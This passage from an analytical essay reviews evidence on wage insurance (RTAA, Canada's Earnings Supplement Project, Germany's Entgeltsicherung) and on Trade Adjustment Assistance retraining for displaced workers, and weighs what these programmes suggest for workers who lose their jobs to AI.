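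Getting more job offers and accepting a larger share of them both shorten the time without work, and fairly small changes in each can together have a large effect. For example, suppose a worker has a 25% chance of an offer each month and would accept four offers in ten. Her chance of finding an acceptable job in any month is 10%, so her search will last ten months on average. If wage insurance raised the chance of an offer to 28% and led her to accept five in ten, her monthly chance would be 14% and her search would last about seven months on average.

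In the simplest version of the model, the top-up lasts as long as the job, but RTAA paid it for at most two years. Suppose the agent has the $40,000 offer and thinks that another six months of searching would get her $48,000. Without wage insurance, the first job pays $80,000 over two years, while waiting brings in $84,500, made up of $12,500 in unemployment benefits and $72,000 in wages. With wage insurance on RTAA's terms, taking the first job brings in $90,000 and waiting brings in only $86,000, because the top-up on a $48,000 job is just $1,000 a year.

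After those two years, though, neither job would come with a top-up, and the better one would pay $8,000 a year more. If she were certain to get it and had savings to live on, she should still wait. Wage insurance is more likely to sway people who doubt that a better offer will come or who can't afford to wait for one.

### Why a quicker return can raise pay

Workers who accept jobs they would once have refused may not end up with lower pay. Their pay would probably fall if job offers stayed equally good throughout a search, but offers probably get worse the longer it takes. Litan argues that people lose skills and motivation during long periods of unemployment. Employers may also wonder why nobody else has hired an applicant with a year's gap on her CV.

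Hyman and colleagues built a fuller version of the model, in which typical wage offers fall by about 2.4% for every three months out of work, a rate taken from research by Johannes Schmieder and others. At that rate, a typical offer of $44,000 at the start would fall to about $40,000 after a year. Workers with wage insurance are less choosy, but they take jobs earlier, when offers are better. In their simulations, these two effects on pay nearly cancel out. Workers return six to eight weeks sooner, and their new jobs pay only $31 to $61 less per quarter, a difference of less than 1%. They come out ahead because of the wages they earn in those extra weeks.

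Wage insurance is also more effective when job offers get worse over time. Job seekers tend to search less as their prospects decline, but the top-up grows as the wages on offer fall, which gives them some reason to keep looking. When Hyman and colleagues assumed that offers did not worsen, the effect on time out of work was about 40% smaller.

The model roughly matches what happened to real workers, although it predicts only about half of the measured reduction in time out of work. The match is weaker evidence for the model because the three economists chose some of its parameters to fit those same results. It is also hard to tell how much harm time out of work does by itself. People who are still searching after a year may be the ones employers liked least at the start, and returning to work sooner would not change that.

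### How it differs from other benefits

Because unemployment insurance stops when the agent takes a job, it makes refusing a poor offer cheaper. Wage insurance makes refusing more expensive. She could receive one after the other, and the two would pull her reservation wage in opposite directions. (Some states also pay partial unemployment benefits to people in low-paid part-time jobs, but those are meant to encourage temporary work, whereas wage insurance is for a new permanent job.)

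A re-employment bonus is a fixed sum for finding a job quickly and keeping it for a set time. With a $2,500 bonus, the agent would get the same amount whether her new job paid $40,000 or $48,000. She would have a reason to hurry, but the $48,000 job would still pay her $8,000 a year more. Wage insurance that covers half the gap between her old and new pay would cut that difference to $4,000. A bonus also goes to people who have lost no pay, but it does not reward anyone for taking a worse-paid job. The bonuses that researchers have tried were only about a tenth as large as the average wage insurance payment, so we can learn little from comparing the results about which design is better for the same money.

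A general wage subsidy depends on what people earn now, regardless of what they earned before. Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project paid half the gap between a person's earnings and a fixed benchmark. With a benchmark of $45,000, the agent would get $2,500 a year in her $40,000 job, and so would a colleague on the same pay who had never earned more. The worker whose pay fell from $80,000 to $50,000 would get nothing. A general subsidy is better for helping people with low pay, but it does not insure anyone against a fall from a good salary.

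### Worse jobs, less training and lower wages

The most common worry about wage insurance is that people will take bad jobs too quickly and be stuck with low pay when the top-up ends. Litan thinks this is one reason why some Democrats have been reluctant to support it. In theory, wage insurance makes people less choosy, but it also helps them get better offers by returning to work sooner. Which effect is larger depends on how fast offers get worse during unemployment and how easily people can move up from a poor first job. Hyman and colleagues found no fall in pay among American workers aged around 50, but settling for the wrong occupation could affect a 30-year-old's pay for longer.

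Wage insurance pays people to work, so someone who might have gone to college for a year has a reason to take a job instead. Supporters reply that people train on the job. Litan writes that people learn new skills best at work, unless they are making a major career change, and that wage insurance supports them while they are learning and their pay is low. I find this only half convincing, because the payment doesn't depend on whether the job teaches anything. The agent would get the same $5,000 a year as a hotel receptionist as she would in a $40,000 apprenticeship. And when a job is fully automated, many people need the major career change that Litan excludes.

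RTAA was an alternative to TAA's usual package of full-time training with income support. According to the Department of Labor's *When 20 CFR 618 Applies*, RTAA recipients could also take TAA training under the rules of 2009, 2011 and 2015, but not under those of 2002 or 2021. Those who trained could work as little as 20 hours a week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2019). TAA's separate training budget, not RTAA, paid for their courses. Once they had received an RTAA payment, they could no longer get the weekly allowance that supported other trainees after their unemployment benefits ran out.

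Employers might also respond by paying less. Suppose the hotel knows that the agent has wage insurance and offers her $36,000 instead of $40,000. The government's top-up rises from $5,000 to $7,000, so the hotel saves $4,000 while her income falls by only $2,000. How much employers could cut pay would depend on the minimum wage and on whether other employers were competing for the same workers.

This risk was small under RTAA. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, employers did not know who they were, and the payments went directly to workers. But everyone would know about a national scheme, and an employer could often guess from an applicant's CV that she was insured. Hyman and colleagues accept that their results might not hold for a much larger programme, because firms and workers would probably behave differently.

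Litan counts on employers paying less, and argues that lower wages would subsidize firms that train new staff and encourage them to fill vacancies. That could happen, but a firm that cut wages and trained nobody would get the same subsidy. Under a large scheme, insured workers could also find work partly by taking vacancies that other job seekers would have filled.

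## What happened when wage insurance was tried

Researchers have measured the effects of wage insurance in the United States, Canada and Germany. The American scheme got people back to work sooner, with no sign of lower pay, and probably saved the government money. The Canadian scheme had a small effect and cost money, and hardly anyone used Germany's. Supporters of wage insurance for workers displaced by AI rely mostly on the American result, so it matters whether that result is typical.

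### Workers just under and just over 50

Comparing people who received payments from RTAA, the American scheme, with people who didn't would not show whether the payments helped. Everyone who received a payment had already found a job, so recipients would look successful even if the payments did nothing. A federally funded evaluation of RTAA's predecessor ran into this problem, and the evaluators had "serious doubts" about their comparison group. Hyman and colleagues instead compared people who were eligible for payments with people who were not, regardless of whether the eligible people claimed them.

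Researchers matched petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to payroll records from 24 states and the District of Columbia. The resulting sample had 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. The government had certified the layoffs of 28,000 as caused by trade and had refused the petitions of the other 48,500. All of the workers had earned at least $3,000 a quarter in the second year before the layoff and went at least one full quarter without work after it.

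Two years after the layoff, employment among certified workers was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the minimum age of 50 than just below it. Among refused workers, who could not get wage insurance at any age, employment was 7.7 points lower just above 50, presumably because disability rules are looser at that age. Adjusting for that difference raises the estimated effect of wage insurance to about 16.5 points.

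Over four years, certified workers just over 50 earned roughly $10,000 more than those just under 50, while among workers refused certification, the older group earned roughly $14,000 less, according to a chart in a summary of the paper by Hyman and colleagues. The estimated gain is the sum of these two gaps, so more than half of it comes from the lower earnings of older workers who never had access to the scheme.

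There is good evidence that certified and refused workers respond alike to the disability rules. These rules loosen again at 55, when wage insurance does not change, and certified workers' employment falls at that age by about as much as refused workers' did at 50. The economists also estimated the effects using the leniency of the official who handled each petition. These estimates were larger but too imprecise to be of much use. The results for certified workers alone, which do not rely on the adjustment, are smaller but still favourable.

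### Sooner back at work, in much the same jobs

With the adjustment, access to wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect then faded and was gone after four years. About 80% of workers found a job at some point in those four years whether or not they had access, but those with access started sooner. Their first spell without work was one quarter shorter, and over the four years they spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work than workers just too young to qualify, who averaged 7.2 quarters.

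They also earned $18,260 more over the four years, not counting the top-ups, a gain of 27% over the $68,630 that workers just under 50 earned. About two thirds of the gain came from spending more time in work. That is consistent with the other figures, since these workers earned roughly $8,000 to $10,000 a quarter in their new jobs, so another 1.26 quarters of work would bring in about $11,000.

The remaining third came from higher pay while in work, mostly in the fourth year. This is harder to explain, because wage insurance gives people a reason to accept lower pay, and most people's payments had ended by then. The fourth year is also the hardest to measure, because the earnings records stop in 2014 and the economists could follow only people laid off earlier for that long. But the gain also kept growing among people laid off in 2009, whom they could follow throughout.

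Wage insurance did not measurably help people move from shrinking industries to growing ones, although some early supporters had hoped it would. Within three years, 63% of workers just under 50, who did not have access to it, had changed industry and 51% worked in a different county. The figures were about the same for workers with access, who had no more employers than those without it and joined firms of similar age and size.

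Their pay in the new jobs grew no faster either. This casts some doubt on Litan's argument that wage insurance supports people while they learn on the job, since pay should rise faster for workers who are learning more. But the study did not measure skills directly.

There is reasonably good evidence that workers with access to wage insurance did not settle for worse jobs. In their first full quarter back at work, they earned $338 more than the others, but the margin of error runs from about $900 less to about $1,600 more, so they could have earned up to 11% less. The estimates for the kind of firm they joined are more precise, and rule out a shift to employers whose typical pay was more than 3% lower.

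### How the scheme could pay for itself

When someone returns to work sooner, the government stops paying unemployment benefits and starts collecting tax on wages. Hyman and colleagues add up these savings for each worker who had access to the scheme, including those who never claimed:

1. Unemployment benefits averaged $5,031 a quarter, so 1.26 fewer quarters out of work saved about $6,300.
2. Tax on the extra earnings over four years brought in about $4,500, for total savings of $10,818.
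3. Recipients got $5,600 in top-ups on average. In an earlier survey, 53% of workers eligible for TAA knew about wage insurance, so the economists multiply the two and put the cost at $2,970 per eligible worker.
4. Administration cost another $149.

Subtracting the costs from the savings leaves the government about $7,700 better off for each eligible worker.

The third step probably overstates the cost, because many people who knew about the scheme never received a payment. Only about half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds who did so received wage insurance. So at most one eligible worker in eight received it, which puts the cost at about $700 per eligible worker. The share was probably higher in the firms the study concentrated on. The calculation also leaves out savings on disability benefits, TAA training and health insurance credits, and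 any extra tax after the fourth year.

The saving on unemployment benefits is less certain because it depends on each quarter out of work costing the government a full quarter of benefits. This is plausible for people who could draw extended benefits while they trained under TAA. But ordinary unemployment insurance (UI) runs out after 26 weeks in most states, so helping someone return to work in the fifth quarter of unemployment rather than the sixth would save nothing on benefits.

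Even if a new scheme saved the government nothing on benefits, the $4,500 in extra tax would cover the $3,119 that the economists allow for top-ups and administration. If the earnings gain was only the $10,000 found among certified workers alone, the extra tax would be about $2,500, and without savings on benefits the scheme would cost the government a little money. With those savings included, the economists find that the scheme pays for itself on the smaller estimate too.

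The calculation also ignores any jobs that insured workers took from other applicants, a cost that would grow with the size of the scheme.

Even a wage insurance scheme with a net cost to the government would compare well with the alternatives. Studies of unemployment insurance usually find that each dollar of net government spending is worth between 40 cents and $1 to the workers who receive benefits.

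### Virginia and the missing trainees

In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021), Hyman, Kovak and colleagues had earlier studied the same scheme using more detailed records from Virginia. They followed 2,030 displaced workers and compared those laid off at ages 50 to 54 with those laid off at 45 to 49. In the older group, 30% received wage insurance. So did 5% of the younger group, because some of them turned 50 in time to claim. For about three years the older workers were more likely to have a job. After that, the two groups were about equally likely to have one, and the older workers earned slightly less.

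This comparison probably understates the benefit of wage insurance, because older workers have worse employment and earnings after a layoff regardless. But the comparison does not support the claim that wage insurance leads to better-paid work in the long run, and it makes the late rise in pay in the national study less certain.

Virginia records show that nearly all the younger workers used TAA's training services, so many were in class while the older workers were back at work. Training may therefore account for part of the early gap in employment, both in Virginia and in the national study. A wage insurance scheme might have a smaller effect on people who would otherwise be looking for work on ordinary unemployment insurance.

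Hyman and his co-authors checked this with their model of job search. When they cut the duration of unemployment benefits from ten quarters to two, the predicted effect of wage insurance on time out of work shrank by less than 7%. The model can also roughly match their findings without including training. This is some reassurance, but it is a simulation, and in both studies every group with access to wage insurance also had access to training.

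### Canada's randomised trial

Canada tested a more generous subsidy in the mid-1990s. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010) describes the trial; Voyer was president of the organisation that ran it. The project enrolled 8,144 people in five cities who had permanently lost a job after at least three years of continuous work. The government offered a randomly chosen half of them 75% of any fall in their pay, up to C$250 a week, if they found a full-time job with a new employer within 26 weeks. The payments would end two years after the offer, so people who found work sooner could collect for longer.

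The offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within the 26 weeks by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the start, the group with the offer was earning 4.6% less on average than the group without it. Voyer thinks a few people may have taken lower-paid jobs than they would otherwise have accepted, which is what critics of wage insurance fear.

Time on unemployment benefits hardly changed, so the government had no savings to offset the payments. Over the 15 months, the project cost the government C$1,340 for each person offered payments, before counting income tax on the payments, and left each of those people C$569 better off on average.

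Only two in ten people received payments, which averaged C$8,705. Six in ten did not find a job in time, and others found one that was part-time or paid as well as the old one. The scheme worked well as insurance for those who received payments. About 44% of them were still receiving top-ups when the two years ran out, so they were still earning less than before they lost their jobs.

In focus groups, workers said the offer had led them to consider entry-level jobs and lower-paid work in other fields, but had not made them search harder or start sooner. Nearly all ruled out moving. In terms of the search model, the offer lowered their reservation wages but did not increase their effort.

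Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project offered lone parents on welfare a more general wage subsidy if they took full-time work. More of them found jobs, but the difference disappeared after the payments stopped, according to the evidence summary *Canadian Self-Sufficiency Project* (2022). The summary puts the net cost to the government at $540 a year per person in the programme, whereas Hyman and colleagues cite the project as another scheme that paid for itself. The pattern over time resembles the one Hyman and colleagues found, in that the subsidy led people to start work sooner but did not permanently raise the number with jobs.

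### Germany's little-used scheme

From 2003 to 2011 Germany offered wage insurance, called Entgeltsicherung, to unemployed people aged 50 and over. It covered half the fall in take-home pay in the first year of a new job and, under its later rules, 30% in the second. People had to apply before they started the job and still have at least 120 days of unemployment benefit left. The new job had to pay the wage in the collective agreement or, where there was none, the usual local rate.

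Wage insurance payments were often modest. Van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016), in *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, give the example of a single person whose gross pay fell from €4,000 to €3,500 a month. After tax and social contributions, the loss was €223 a month. The scheme paid €111 of that, raising the person's new take-home pay by about 5%.

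In an early study, *Eingliederungszuschüsse und Entgeltsicherung für Ältere*, Ammermüller, Boockmann and colleagues (2006) tested whether the scheme's launch had helped people just over 50 find work. They compared the change in this group's chances of finding work with the change for people aged 48 and 49, who were too young to claim, and found no significant effect. But only 4,700 people joined the scheme in 2003 and 6,400 in 2004, so even if it had helped all of them, the figures for the whole age group would barely have changed.

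Van den Berg and his co-authors then tested whether people simply did not know about the scheme. In October 2011 they posted a brochure to 2,600 eligible men chosen at random and compared them with about 20,000 who did not get one. The brochure raised the share who knew of the scheme by about 20 percentage points and, among men in their fifties, raised claims by 2 to 3 points.

Despite these extra claims, 5 percentage points fewer men aged 50 to 54 found work in the following three months, and the researchers conclude that the extra claims were pure windfall. Men aged 55 to 59 who got the brochure were 4 percentage points more likely to have found work by the end of 2012. But this gap appeared only after the scheme had closed to new entrants at the end of 2011, so wage insurance can't have topped up the pay in those additional jobs. The brochure had no effect on men aged 60 and over.

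About three quarters of the men in a follow-up survey knew about the scheme by then, so lack of awareness was not the main obstacle. More than 70% thought it a suitable way to help older people back to work. Yet only 1% of the men in the study used it in its last three months. Few had the chance, because only 6% found a job of any kind in that time.

### Whether the rules explain the difference

| | United States: RTAA | Canada: Earnings Supplement Project | Germany: Entgeltsicherung |
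|---|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | Workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to trade | Workers displaced after three years or more of continuous work | Unemployed people aged 50 and over |
| Share of the pay gap covered | 50% for up to two years | 75%, ending two years after the offer | 50%, then 30% in the second year |
| Main hurdle | New job paying no more than $50,000 | Full-time job within 26 weeks | Application before starting the job |
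| Share who received payments | At most about one in eight | Two in ten | 1% of the men studied, in the last three months |
| Effect on employment | 8 to 17 points higher for two years | 4.4 points higher within 26 weeks | No clear effect |

Hyman and colleagues suggest that the Canadian and German schemes did worse because of their rules. More than 40% of the Americans over 50 who found work took longer than 26 weeks to do so, so they would have missed Canada's deadline. Germany's requirement to apply in advance would have excluded anyone who heard about the scheme after starting a job.

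This is fairly convincing for Germany, because a small payment with several conditions, aimed at people who were finding very few jobs, could not have had much effect. The German studies therefore provide little evidence about how a simpler and more generous scheme would do.

The Canadian result is harder to dismiss. The 26-week deadline explains why few people received payments, but not why the offer had so little effect during those 26 weeks. The subsidy was larger than the American one, and a deadline should make people hurry. Much of the effect in the United States also came early, among people who had been out of work for just one quarter.

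Low take-up does not explain the difference either, since a larger share of people received payments in Canada than in the United States as a whole. Everyone in the Canadian group also received the offer personally, whereas only about half of the eligible Americans had heard of theirs. Sample size does not explain the difference, because a trial with about 4,000 people in each group can detect a difference in employment of 2 or 3 percentage points, although Hyman and his co-authors call the Canadian sample small.

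That last fact also makes the American estimate look too large. If half of the eligible workers knew about the scheme, and only they could respond to it, their average gain would have to be about $36,500, more than half of what workers just under 50 earned in four years. More people probably knew about it in the firms that the study concentrated on, but the implied gain is still a lot to expect from a payment that averaged $5,600.

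The margins of error allow for a smaller effect. The reduction in time out of work could be anything from about 0.4 to 2.1 quarters, and the economists' own search model predicts about half a quarter. An effect of that size would be much easier to reconcile with the Canadian trial. Most likely, wage insurance does speed up the return to work, but by less than the headline American figures suggest. If so, it is also unclear whether a new scheme would pay for itself, because the Canadian one did not.

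### How far the American result carries over

The American study measures the effect at age 50, while the average displaced worker is about 40. Hyman and his co-authors think younger workers might be more willing to change industry because they have more years to benefit from new skills, but the study has no direct evidence on this.

The workers in the study had lost their jobs in the years after the Great Recession, many of them from manufacturing plants. Only 17% of the certified workers had a college degree, compared with 28% of displaced workers generally, and graduates hold many of the office jobs that AI could affect. The economists found no significant differences in the effect by education, sex, race or local unemployment, but with so few graduates they could easily have missed a difference by education. The results end in 2014, but RTAA ran until 2022, so researchers could repeat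 the study on later layoffs.

The main sample also consists of firms whose workers were especially likely to claim. The economists selected these firms using a statistical model of past claims, keeping about half of the certified petitions. This is a sensible way to measure what wage insurance does when people know about it. When the economists made the selection more or less strict, the four-year gain in earnings ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000, and it was larger where they expected more people to claim.

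A new scheme would have to make sure workers knew about it. Just over 30,000 people received RTAA payments between 2009 and 2021, and TAA as a whole failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). A national scheme open to everyone would be easier to publicise than one that depended on a government ruling about each layoff.

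Full automation would be a harder test than any of these schemes has faced. Most of the Americans changed industry and still gained from wage insurance, which is encouraging, but the study did not track whether they changed occupation. A bookkeeper who moved from a furniture factory to a hospital would count as changing industry, even though she was still a bookkeeper. If software did all the bookkeeping, she could not make that move, and her first job in a new occupation might pay far less than the jobs these workers found. Wage insurance would then pay her more, up to its limit, but none of the three countries' results show whether it would help her find work sooner.

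## What Trade Adjustment Assistance did for displaced workers

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the larger programme that included RTAA, was meant mainly to let people put off taking a new job while they trained, whereas wage insurance pays them to take one. Marinescu modelled her AI Adjustment Insurance on TAA, and Transition Wages in Wyden's bill would work similarly. Two large studies differ on how well TAA worked. One found that it raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. The other found that four years after losing their jobs, participants were earning less than similar workers, or at best no more.

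### Tuition and a weekly allowance

Congress created TAA in 1962, when President Kennedy was seeking lower tariffs. Once the government had certified that trade caused a layoff, the workers could choose a training course, and TAA paid the fees, normally for up to two years. Trainees who had used up their unemployment insurance (UI) then received a weekly allowance equal to their UI benefit. UI and the allowance together could last 130 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the last 13 were only for people who needed them to finish a course. If the customer service agent had lost her job to imports, she could have received $480 a week while she trained, up to a total of $62,400, compared with $12,500 from ordinary UI.

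Most people received much less than the maximum. A fact sheet, *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), puts the average at about $13,000 for training and $23,000 for income support, or $36,000 for a worker who received both. It reports that the programme has helped more than 5 million people since 1974. Congress set aside $540 million for the programme in the 2022 fiscal year, before automatic cuts.

Kennedy had said the program emphasized "adjustment" more than "assistance", but many participants never trained. In fiscal year 2021, 51% trained, 11% received wage insurance, and fewer than 1% got help moving or searching for work elsewhere. The share in training was about the same in the mid-2000s. At that time, officials could waive the training requirement for the first 26 weeks of the allowance, for instance for people about to retire, so TAA simply extended unemployment benefits for those who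 received waivers.

Most of the courses were short and practical. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reports that 62% of TAA workers took vocational courses, 18% went to community college or a similar programme, 15% took remedial classes and fewer than 1% trained on the job. Between 2001 and 2007, the occupations they most often trained for included computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator and medical assistant. Some hardly changed field; men's clothing workers, for example, often trained as sewing machine operators.

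### Lenient and strict investigators

Benjamin Hyman, who later worked on the American study of wage insurance, compared workers whose cases went to lenient government investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones. The investigators decided whether trade had caused each layoff. Their supervisors assigned cases mainly by workload, but also by experience with an industry or company. For each case, Hyman rated the investigator, one of about 250, by the share of their other cases they approved. An investigator who handled mostly textile plants might have had good reason to approve more cases, so he compared workers only within narrow industries. A worker whose investigator had an approval rate 10 percentage points higher was about 6 points more likely to be approved.

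He linked the petitions to payroll records from 24 states and the District of Columbia, covering about 300,000 displaced workers between 1990 and 2011. His main estimates use 177,000 of these workers, all of whom had worked steadily before the layoff and never earned more than $50,000 in a year. They had earned about $27,000 on average.

In Hyman's simple comparison, approved workers earned $964 a year less than refused workers after the training period. But when he used only the variation in approval that came from differences among investigators, approved workers earned $10,256 a year more. The simple comparison is misleading because the two groups came from different kinds of plant, and imports were often shrinking the approved workers' industries.

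### Gains that faded within ten years

Workers approved for Trade Adjustment Assistance gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. After ten years, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than they would have without approval, but by then the yearly gain had fallen to zero.

Hyman attributes about two thirds of the $50,000 gain to more time in work and one third to higher wages. The split is rough. He estimated that approved workers worked an extra 0.64 of a quarter each year, multiplied that by what refused workers typically earned in a quarter, and treated the rest of the gain as higher pay.

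The total looks too large for what these workers received. It is an average across everyone with an approved layoff, including people who never used the programme. D'Amico and Schochet (2012) report in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* that only about half of eligible workers in the mid-2000s used a significant TAA service, and about half of those took a course that TAA paid for. If only users benefited, they would have had to gain about $100,000 each. If the whole benefit came from training, each trainee would have had to gain about $200,000, or $20,000 a year for people who used to earn $27,000 a year. Take-up was probably higher in Hyman's sample, since he left out better-paid workers, but take-up would have to be far higher to make the figure plausible. Hyman instead concludes that his estimate understates the benefit to those who used the programme.

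Hyman thinks the gains faded because short vocational courses taught skills that employers wanted for only a few years. His best evidence is that the gains did not fade in states where people typically trained for longer. But those states may have had better colleges or faster-growing employers, and the gains could also have faded because workers who were refused assistance caught up. He also found no effect on formal education. This fits his explanation but is weak support for it, because the records distinguish only four levels of schooling and the Census Bureau had to estimate the level for most workers, so a vocational certificate would barely show up.

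If Hyman is right about the courses, a certificate short enough to complete during 26 weeks of Transition Wages might raise earnings for only a few years.

TAA seems to have helped most in places where work was scarce. In counties with above-median unemployment, approval made workers 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Ordinarily only about a quarter did either. The earnings gains were almost twice as large in these counties as elsewhere, and they were concentrated among people who moved. TAA's grants for moving can't explain this, because moving and job-search grants together made up less than 0.1% of spending. Training may have opened jobs with more distant employers. The moves also make it less likely that trainees took local jobs that other applicants would have filled, although Hyman did not test this directly.

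Hyman calculated TAA's rate of return to society. He compared ten years of extra earnings with the cost of the courses, the earnings that workers gave up while training, and the wider economic cost of taxes and longer benefits. Taxes cost the economy more than the revenue they raise, because they discourage some work and investment. If that extra cost is 25 cents for each dollar raised, TAA returned 9.1% a year. At 50 cents the return falls to 4.0%, and at 75 cents it is zero. Unlike the wage insurance in Hyman's later study, TAA did not bring in enough extra tax to cover its cost to the government.

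Hyman estimates that workers, who paid nothing for the courses, earned a return of 49.5% a year on the income they gave up. He finds it puzzling that so few people used a programme with such a high return. One possible explanation is that the actual return was lower than he estimates.

The Census Bureau reissued *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* as a working paper in 2022, with the same headline results.

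### The official evaluation

The Department of Labor commissioned its own evaluation in 2004. The researchers could not offer TAA at random, because every eligible worker was entitled to it. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) instead matched participants in 26 states with UI claimants who had lost manufacturing jobs in the same areas at about the same time and were similar in age, schooling, occupation and former pay. Most had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, and the researchers surveyed them over the next four years.

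TAA led people to train. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with 6 weeks for the matched workers, and 51% gained a credential, compared with 21%. But in the fourth year, participants earned about $3,300 less than the matched workers, although they worked almost as many weeks.

Among trainees who had taken occupational courses and had a job in the fourth year, only 37% were working in the occupation they had trained for. The share was more than half for people who had trained as health care practitioners or for production or transport jobs, but only about a third for those who had trained for office work.

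Younger participants had caught up with the matched workers by the middle of the third year, but older participants were still behind at the end of the fourth. People who took the allowance without a TAA course seem to have done worse than trainees, though the researchers caution that the two groups may have differed from the start.

D'Amico and Schochet also found that trainees who started their courses sooner had better results. Equitable Growth makes speed one of its three principles for future schemes. The length of the course made no apparent difference. This seems to conflict with Hyman's finding about states with longer training, but four years may be too short to see the gains from short courses fade.

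D'Amico and Schochet estimate that TAA left society $53,802 worse off for each participant, and that participants themselves bore about half of the loss. The loss arose mainly because participants earned less than the matched workers, both during their average of 80 weeks in the programme and after most had returned to work. To come out ahead, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the matched workers from the fifth year until retirement. If the gains faded by year ten, as Hyman found, they would have to be much larger until then.

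The calculation leaves out any help TAA gave in getting free-trade laws passed. D'Amico and Schochet think even a modest contribution would make the programme worth its cost. But that benefit would go to the economy as a whole and would not show that TAA helped the people who trained.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Hyman | Official evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose earnings | Everyone approved for TAA, whether or not they used it | People who used a significant TAA service |
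| Comparison | Workers whose cases went to stricter investigators | Similar UI claimants in the same areas |
| Period | Payroll records from 1990 to 2011 | Job losses mostly in 2005 and 2006 |
| Follow-up | Ten years | Four years |
| Effect on earnings | About $50,000 more in total, with no yearly gain left by year ten | $3,300 less in year four, or no different from people who had used up their UI |
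| Result for society | A return of 0% to 9.1% a year | A loss of $53,802 per participant |

Supporters of TAA, such as the Century Foundation, often argue that four years is too short a follow-up for a programme in which people can spend two of those years in full-time training. That is a fair criticism of the cost estimate, but it does not explain why the two studies disagree. In Hyman's data, the gains were large soon after training and then shrank, so year four should have been one of the better years.

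The recession explains more of the difference. About half of the trainees in the official evaluation finished their courses after the recession began, when few employers were hiring. The matched workers had spent much less time in training, and many had found jobs before the downturn. The same could happen to people who retrain after AI layoffs if companies wait for a downturn to automate, as Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects. But the recession probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Participants who took the allowance without a TAA course did no better, although some of them were close to retirement.

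The comparison group probably matters most. Two people of the same age, schooling and former pay can have very different job prospects. Someone with a good job offer will not sign up for a two-year course, so the participants were mostly people without good offers. The matched workers included people with and without such offers, and researchers cannot match people on offers they do not know about.

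The result is sensitive to the choice of comparison group. When the evaluation's researchers compared participants only with people who had used up their UI, the $3,300 shortfall disappeared, and participants worked about three weeks more in the fourth year. This comparison probably overstates TAA's benefits, because it leaves out matched workers who found jobs quickly but keeps any participants who did. D'Amico and Schochet treat the two results as lower and upper limits on the true effect.

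Hyman's method largely avoids this problem because workers do not choose their investigator. But it measures TAA's effect only in borderline cases, where one investigator would blame trade for a layoff and another would not. Hyman points out that automation may have contributed to some of these layoffs. That makes his result a little more relevant to AI, but less informative about workers whose plants closed purely because of imports.

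The most plausible reading of the two studies is that TAA raised earnings for several years in ordinary times, by well under $50,000 per approved worker, but did little for people who finished training in a deep recession.

### The critics' case

Solon and Gramm write that earlier programmes "have done little to benefit those making the transition" and have raised costs for society as a whole. The official evaluation supports both claims. Hyman's results contradict the first, and they support the second only if taxation is very costly, with each dollar of tax costing the economy more than an extra 75 cents.

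The warning that safety nets could leave people idle is partly right. TAA participants took longer than the matched workers to return to work, but apart from a small shortfall in the first year, they were in either work or training about as often. They were therefore idle only if the training was useless. The warning applies much better to people who took the allowance without a TAA course, whose employment and earnings stayed below those of the matched workers throughout the four years. A new scheme could limit this by granting fewer waivers of the training requirement, but that would push some people into unsuitable courses, such as a two-year programme for someone about to retire.

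Defenders of TAA overstate their case too. Hyman finds that the return is modest at best after discounting gains that arrive over ten years and counting the economic cost of the taxes that fund the program. The Century Foundation makes neither adjustment when it says the $50,000 gain "far exceeds" the cost of the services.

### Closed since July 2022

TAA closed because its legal authority expired under the 2015 law that last renewed it. That law also tightened the rules for the final year. From July 2021, the annual limit on training funds fell from $450 million to $220 million, and workers whose jobs had moved to countries without a US free-trade agreement, such as China, mostly lost their eligibility. The House passed extensions as part of larger bills in November 2021 and February 2022, but neither became law. The government has not been allowed to certify more layoffs since 1 July 2022.

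Some workers whose layoffs the government had already certified lost their benefits because they were still in their jobs on that date. They included about 1,925 people at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois. Only 6,886 people took part in TAA in the 2023 fiscal year.

Petitions kept arriving after the program's termination. By 9 December 2024, 995 petitions covering an estimated 150,058 workers were pending, according to *TAA Termination Impacts*, but the law forbids investigating them. If the government approved them at the long-run rate of about 63% of workers, some 95,000 people would qualify. Many of the petitions concern office work, including layoffs at Google, Intuit and Wells Fargo and at the call-centre companies Teleperformance and TTEC. The U.S. Department of Labor shut down its online filing system in May 2025.

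The Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act would reopen the programme as well as raise RTAA's limits. Representative Linda Sánchez introduced it on 4 March 2026 as H.R. 7805, and it was still in the Ways and Means Committee in September. The bill addresses several of the weaknesses that the two studies found. If state or national unemployment was at least 5.5% when people finished a course, they could receive the allowance for up to 26 more weeks while they looked for work. That would have helped trainees who graduated into the 2008 recession.

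Colleges and other training providers would have to show that they can place people in jobs. To raise take-up, the government could contact eligible workers directly and hire other workers to tell them about the programme. Workers would also qualify more easily, because trade would only need to have contributed to a layoff, not "contributed importantly" as the old rules required.

The bill would still cover only job losses linked to trade. The customer service agent could get free tuition and a weekly allowance for retraining if her employer moved her job to the Philippines, but not if it replaced her with software.

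## Which retraining leads to better work

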